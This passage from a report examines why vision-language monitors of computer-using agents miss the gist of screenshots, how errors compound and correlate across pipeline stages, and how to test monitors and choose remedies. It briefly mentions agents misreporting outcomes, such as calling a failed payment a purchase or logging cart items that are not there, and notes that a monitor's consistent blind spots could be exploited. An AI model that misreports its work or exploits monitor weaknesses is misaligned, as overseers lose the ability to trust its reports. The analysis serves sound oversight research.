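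4. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, and with an encoder that has random weights, to check that the probes are not solving the task by themselves.
5. Show the full model the same test images, with worked examples to make sure that it understands the question.

Guessing would score 33.3%. If the full model did no better than that, the probe results would suggest where the information was lost:

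| Last encoder layer | After projection | Likely place of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Encoder, unless the probes are too simple |
| Well above chance | Near chance | Projection |
| Well above chance | Well above chance | Language model |

A high score in the middle layers and a low one in the last layer would suggest that the content is lost within the encoder. The first row of the table would still be the hardest to interpret, because topology depends on many patches and a simple probe may not be able to combine them.

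The same method could test gist directly, using pairs of order forms that differ only in the banner. One banner would show that the payment had failed, and the other a discount offer of the same size and colour. The researchers would give the full model an open instruction and check how it described the address, chairs, total and payment. If the probe could tell the two forms apart but the model left out the failed payment and described every other field correctly, this would be a gist failure that began after the encoder.

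## What do these misses do to a monitoring pipeline, and what reduces them?

When a vision-language model in a monitoring pipeline misses the gist, a later judge that reads only the model's descriptions cannot recover it. A second model tends to make many of the same mistakes, and extra checks produce false alerts that someone has to review. Several remedies look promising, but researchers have tested most of them only on artificial images, written scenarios or benchmarks.

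### Following 100 problems through a pipeline

Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions with computer-using agents, and 100 of them contain a serious problem, such as a failed payment that the agent reported as a purchase. The pipeline has four stages. All the rates are illustrative:

| Stage | Success rate | Problems remaining, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The screenshots capture the problem | 95% | 95 |
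| A model's description includes the gist | 80% | 76 |
| A text judge flags the description | 95% | 72 |
| A person acts on the alert | 90% | 65 |

Each rate applies only to the problems that got through the stage before, so the overall rate is the product:

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.65$$

The pipeline catches 65 of the 100 problems, even though three of its four stages succeed at least 90% of the time. The description stage accounts for 19 of the 35 losses. A perfect judge would raise the total only to 68, while perfect descriptions would raise it to 81.

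Some of the 20% of descriptions that omit the gist here would also get details wrong, so not all of them are gist failures. Nobody has measured the true figure for a working pipeline. Multiplying rates from separate tests would not give it, because the problems that reach each stage are not a random sample. For example, a failure notice in small grey type is harder for both the model and the person.

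Better reasoning cannot help a text judge recover details that the model's description leaves out. Suppose two sessions end on the same order form, but the payment failed in one and succeeded in the other. If the model describes only the name, address, chairs and total, it produces the same text for both, so the judge has to flag both sessions or neither.

At best, the judge could flag that the description omits whether the payment went through, and request another check. That works only if the designers foresaw that payment status would matter, and a model or a person still has to return to the screenshot. Giving the judge the screenshot as well as the description means it no longer depends on the description alone, although it may then miss the banner. Nothing after the capture stage can recover an event that happened between two screenshots or video frames.

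### Why a second model helps less than expected

A second model could describe the same screenshots, and the judge could flag a session if either description showed a problem. If each model misses the gist 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the rate is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is each model's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, both miss the gist 12% of the time. In other words, when one model has missed it, the other also misses it 60% of the time. A second model with independent errors would raise the number of problems caught from 65 to 78. With a correlation of 0.5, it would raise the number only to 71.

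A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic for at least some visual questions. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 openly available models from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 when they came from the same family and 0.53 when they came from different families. Most models scored between 74% and 86%, so their error rates were also close to those in the example.

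A weighted vote of all 17 models was 86.7% accurate, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

Some of this correlation probably comes from ambiguous questions, which lower every model's score. The models are also well behind today's best, and most of the questions were not about gist.

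Newer models share visual errors too, though less often when they come from different companies. Asking the same model again is a weak check because it often repeats its error. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compared pairs of attempts to point to an item in an image. When GPT-6.1 made an error, a second call to GPT-6.1 chose the same wrong point 83% of the time, while a different model did so 39% of the time. The corresponding figures were 64% and 29% for Sonnet 5.5, and 73% and 48% for Gemini 3.8.

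Checking GPT-6.1's answers with a different model worked only moderately better than calling GPT-6.1 again. Both checks flagged an answer when the two calls disagreed, and the system accepted the same share of answers either way. The different model exposed 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, and the repeat call exposed 6.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions about small details. Some of the wrong options were mistakes that three models had made earlier when they saw the full image. These options made up 71.7% of the 28 models' wrong choices, compared with 54.5% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. In an extreme case from *Geometric Parrots* (2026), nine of ten models got a spatial question wrong, and six of those nine gave the same answer.

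Text judges also make correlated errors, which affects the third stage of the pipeline. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as between Google's Gemini judges.

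More accurate judges shared more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend for language models generally. Upgrading both models in a pair may therefore reduce misses but make the remaining ones harder for either model to catch. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found less error overlap between leading judges and openly available ones. Pairing a leading judge with an openly available one might catch more misses, but the weaker model would also add its own errors.

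Two models can also miss the same thing because they received the same instruction. In Shin's rib-counting experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini left the star out of every answer, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the omission. Changing one model's instruction might have helped more than adding a third model.

None of these studies measured how often different models miss the same gist. If a monitor consistently misreads certain images, someone who knew which ones could exploit that.

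### What false alerts cost

Shin's critic, the second model that checked reports for omissions, raised a false alert in about 12% of the harmless text scenarios. At that rate, it would raise 1,188 false alerts on the 9,900 harmless sessions. Even if it also flagged all 100 real problems, only 7.8% of its 1,288 alerts would be real. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alert would need about 43 hours.

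Shin had only 24 harmless cases, so the estimate of the false-alarm rate is very rough. If the actual rate were 3%, the critic would raise 297 false alerts, and up to 25% of all its alerts would be real. If it were 32%, the critic would raise 3,168 false alerts, and at most 3% of all its alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about 1%, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

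One way to reduce the load is to use the critic only where a miss would do serious harm. Suppose a simple rule selects the 1,000 sessions in which the agent spent money, which include 90 of the 100 problems. The critic would raise about 109 false alerts, and up to 45% of its alerts would be real. It would not check the sessions containing the other ten problems.

A team can also set a limit on false alarms before switching the alerts on. Suh and colleagues describe this method for their check on an agent's next action. They first run the check in shadow mode, where it scores each action but blocks nothing, and then choose the lowest threshold that keeps wrongly interrupted runs within a fixed limit. The same method would work for a monitor that produces a score, although a higher threshold would also miss more problems.

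False alerts can make the next stage less reliable. Studies cited in *Veritas-RPM* (2026) report that 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors require no action, and that clinicians respond more slowly to real events when most alerts are false. A critic's false-alert rate of 92% would fall within that range.

Improving one of the pipeline's rates can therefore worsen another. If a critic recovered every omitted gist, the number of problems caught would rise from 65 to 81, provided that people still acted on 90% of real alerts. If a large number of false alerts reduced that share to 72%, the pipeline would again catch only 65.

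### What people notice when they review an agent's work

90% may be too optimistic for the human stage, even without a flood of alerts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company checked answers that a computer-using agent had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong.

Each participant checked four answers with a standard display, which showed the agent's steps beside its screenshots. They checked four others with a new display that added highlights, a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, all linked to the relevant screenshots. These were the results:

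| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence in those approvals, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts in the second row, derived from the published averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

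One possible reason is that the researchers built the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed the requirement as complete. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A person who relies on a description without checking the screen has the same problem as the text judge.

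If people acted on only 13 of every 24 real problems, as these participants did, the example pipeline would catch 39 of the 100 instead of 65. That estimate is probably too low, because the participants had no alert telling them that something was wrong and had only about five minutes to check each answer. An alert that names the failed payment and marks the banner gives a reviewer much more information than a list of steps.

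People do seem to need that kind of cue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the automatic checks had not revealed. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They usually did some extra checking, but it often could not have exposed the defect.

Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is tentative because it comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, a reviewer may be least alert when real problems are rare.

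Supervision can also narrow people's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who watched an agent use websites focused on its path and noticed less of the surrounding page. They still fell for fewer manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. A reviewer who checks only the step named in an alert could similarly miss a banner elsewhere on the page.

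### How to test a monitor

A useful test has to show how often a monitor fails and at which stage. It could work as follows:

1. Collect evidence from the pipeline itself, at the resolution and frame rate that the monitor receives. Keep the full recordings too, in order to count problems that never reached the monitor.
2. Ask several people to study each item without a time limit and agree on its gist. Write one question about the gist and several about the details.
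3. Match each problem with a harmless case that looks similar, such as the same order form with a discount banner instead of a failure notice.
4. Give the monitor the narrow instruction it will use in practice and, in a separate conversation, an open instruction.
5. Ask the gist and detail questions in further separate conversations, so that they do not give away what to look for.
6. Mark the gist and the details of every answer separately. Calculate the gist-failure rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.
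7. If the pipeline uses two models, count the problems that both of them miss.

Comparing the answers about one item suggests where to look for a remedy:

| Direct gist question | Open instruction | Narrow instruction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Gist omitted | Gist omitted | The model does not recognise the gist |
| Right | Gist omitted | Gist omitted | The model recognises the gist but does not select it |
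| Right | Gist included | Gist omitted | The instruction is too narrow |
| Right | Gist included | Gist included | Any remaining miss happens at a later stage |

The harmless cases test whether a monitor can recognize a problem or just reports one every time. A monitor that reported a failed payment on every order form would catch every failed payment, but it would also raise a false alarm on every form that only had a discount banner.

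Shin proposes a pass mark based on the same comparison. A monitor with a narrow task would have to report unrequested hazards at no less than a fixed fraction of the rate it achieves under an open instruction. This would expose omissions caused by the instruction, but a poor monitor could still pass. If it reported 50% of hazards under the open instruction and 48% under the narrow one, it would reach 96% of its open-instruction rate while missing more than half of the hazards. The test therefore also needs an absolute limit on misses.

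A monitor that misses nothing in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 30 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no misses. One miss in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it below 1%.

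Only cases with a real problem count as trials for the miss rate. If 1% of sessions have one, collecting 300 naturally occurring problems would take about 30,000 sessions. Most testers will have to stage some failures, which may be more obvious than real ones. The trials must also differ, because 300 screenshots of the same red banner mostly test whether the model notices that banner. Only answers with correct details count as trials for the gist-failure rate, so that test needs more images than the formula suggests.

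The test needs a similar number of harmless cases. Zero false alerts in 300 harmless cases would still be consistent with up to about 99 false alerts in the 9,900 harmless sessions. A test with 300 problems would also be large enough to show whether a second model is worth adding. If two models each miss 20% of the problems, they would share about 12 misses if their errors were independent and about 36 if the correlation were 0.5. With only 24 problems, they would share about one or three, and chance could easily hide that difference.

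The results apply to one version of the model with one prompt and one image size. Replacing the model means repeating the test, even if the new model scores higher on general benchmarks.

### Comparing the remedies

Five remedies address different causes of a missed gist, and their costs differ widely:

| Remedy | Most relevant evidence | Main cost | Tested on real monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
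| Shrunken copy beside the full image | Artificial pictures with hidden content | A few more visual tokens | No |
| Open description before the narrow question | Chest images with added objects, and written scenarios | A longer answer and more false reports | No |
| Independent critic | 24 written scenarios with an omitted finding | Another model call and false alerts | No |
| Training on global and zoomed views | 13 benchmarks, about half of them on fine detail | Training, which requires access to the model | No |
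| Checks of machine state | Desktop tasks from benchmarks | Read access to the computer, and time | No, but tested on agents' runs |

### A shrunken copy beside the full image

When Li and colleagues shrank their pictures, models recognised nearly all the hidden content, but the models saw only the small versions. A monitor checking an order form would need both versions, because the address and total would be illegible in the small one. Li and colleagues did not test whether models use the small version when they also have the large one.

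Adding the copy would increase the number of patches by only about 1% at the patch and image sizes used earlier. The copy's size matters more than this small increase. Li and colleagues tested one picture at several sizes on five models. All five recognised the hidden text when the picture was between 32 and 128 pixels, and none did at larger sizes. Changing the brightness and contrast at full size almost never helped.

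A small copy of the image should help most when the gist is a large shape or arrangement. It might make a red banner more prominent, but the model could not use it to determine whether the banner announced a failed payment or a sale. A fair trial would compare the full image alone, the small copy alone and both together, and would include detail questions to check that the extra image did not make the model's answers about details worse.

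### An open description before the narrow question

When a narrow instruction causes the omission, the most direct remedy is to ask the monitor for everything notable. The monitor would describe the screenshot under this open instruction before receiving the question about the delivery address, and the judge would see both answers. This needs no new model and could use the pipeline's existing screenshots.

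Shin's results support the idea, since all four models reported the star more often under the open instruction than while counting ribs. But Shin gave the two instructions separately, so the experiment didn't test whether a model that has already described the star would also mention it when answering the narrow question. Sending the open description straight to the judge would avoid relying on the second answer.

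The drawback is more false reports, which Shin found even in images with nothing added. Asking a model to reason for longer may not solve this. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added about 16 false items per screen across 20 screens, without reducing misses.

An open description also cannot help when the model does not recognise the gist, or recognises it but leaves it out. A short list of fixed questions, such as whether the page shows an error, could catch some of those cases, but it would cover only problems the designers had thought of.

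### An independent critic

Shin's critic recovered every omitted finding at the cost of one extra model call per report, but it worked only from text.

For screenshots, the critic would need the original image, because a critic that reads only descriptions has the same limit as the text judge. The evidence on shared errors is also a reason to use a critic from a different company than the first model. The critic's instruction should be open-ended even if the first model's was narrow, because otherwise both may leave out the same thing for the same reason. These choices are reasonable, but no study has tested them together on gist failures.

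Whether a critic is worth using depends mainly on its false-alarm rate. A rate of 12% could be acceptable in a pipeline that checks 50 high-value transactions a day, since it would produce about six false alerts. For the 10,000 sessions in the example, the same critic would probably be useful only if another rule first narrowed down which sessions it checked.

### Training on global and zoomed views

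Models often recognise a detail in an enlarged crop that they could not make out in the full image. ZoomGain, the method devised by Shen and colleagues, turns that difference into training questions:

1. A model describes the full image. A language model uses the description to propose targets, such as a particular runner, and three models must agree on where each target is.
2. A model describes the target twice, once from the full image with a box around it and once from an enlarged crop.
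3. A language model finds a fact that is clear only in the crop, such as the colour of the runner's shoes, and writes a question about it for the full image.
4. Several models try to answer from the crop. The software keeps the question only if they answer reliably, and discards it if models can also answer without any image.

Shen and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 9,000 such questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Average scores on 13 other benchmarks rose from 57.9 to 64.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 59.8 to 66.1 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Training on a different set of questions about the same images raised the scores only to 58.9 and 62.5, so the choice of questions mattered as well as the extra training.

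These gains do not show that the training would reduce gist failures. ZoomGain's questions are deliberately about things that are hard to see in the full image, while a gist failure involves missing something that people would notice there. Better perception of detail could even raise the gist-failure rate. In the invented results for 400 images, the model missed the gist of 60, and 36 of those answers had correct details. If training corrected all the details but left the gist unchanged, the rate would rise from 10.7% to 15%, because all 60 misses would count as gist failures.

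A version aimed at gist would reverse the comparison and build questions from facts that a model reports from a shrunken image but omits from its description of the full one. Li and colleagues' pictures show that such cases exist, but Shen and colleagues did not try this version.

Training adds no cost each time the monitor examines an image, but it requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier to train it.

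### Checks of machine state

A monitor for computer-using agents can sometimes check the outcome without the screenshot. It could query the shop's database for the order, and a missing order would reveal the failed payment even if no model had noticed the banner. Because this check uses different evidence, it is less likely to share the errors of models that read the screen.

Suppose half of the 100 problems leave a record, and a state check finds 90% of those. If the judge is equally likely to miss problems with and without a record, the check would raise the number caught from 65 to 76. A second vision model would add only slightly more if its errors were independent of the judge's, and the evidence suggests they would not be.

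This remedy has the strongest support because Suh and colleagues tested it on real agent runs, though on benchmark tasks, and a human annotator agreed with most of the rejections they reviewed. Each check takes time and needs permission to read files and databases that may hold private information. It may also need a program's latest data, because saved files can be out of date.

An accurate record can also fail to answer the right question. Two of the tasks that Suh and colleagues reviewed were impossible, including one that asked for a photograph from a folder with no photographs. The judges suggested ways to finish both instead of reporting that they were impossible. A photograph attached to an insurance claim, or a video of a fall, may have no machine state to consult.
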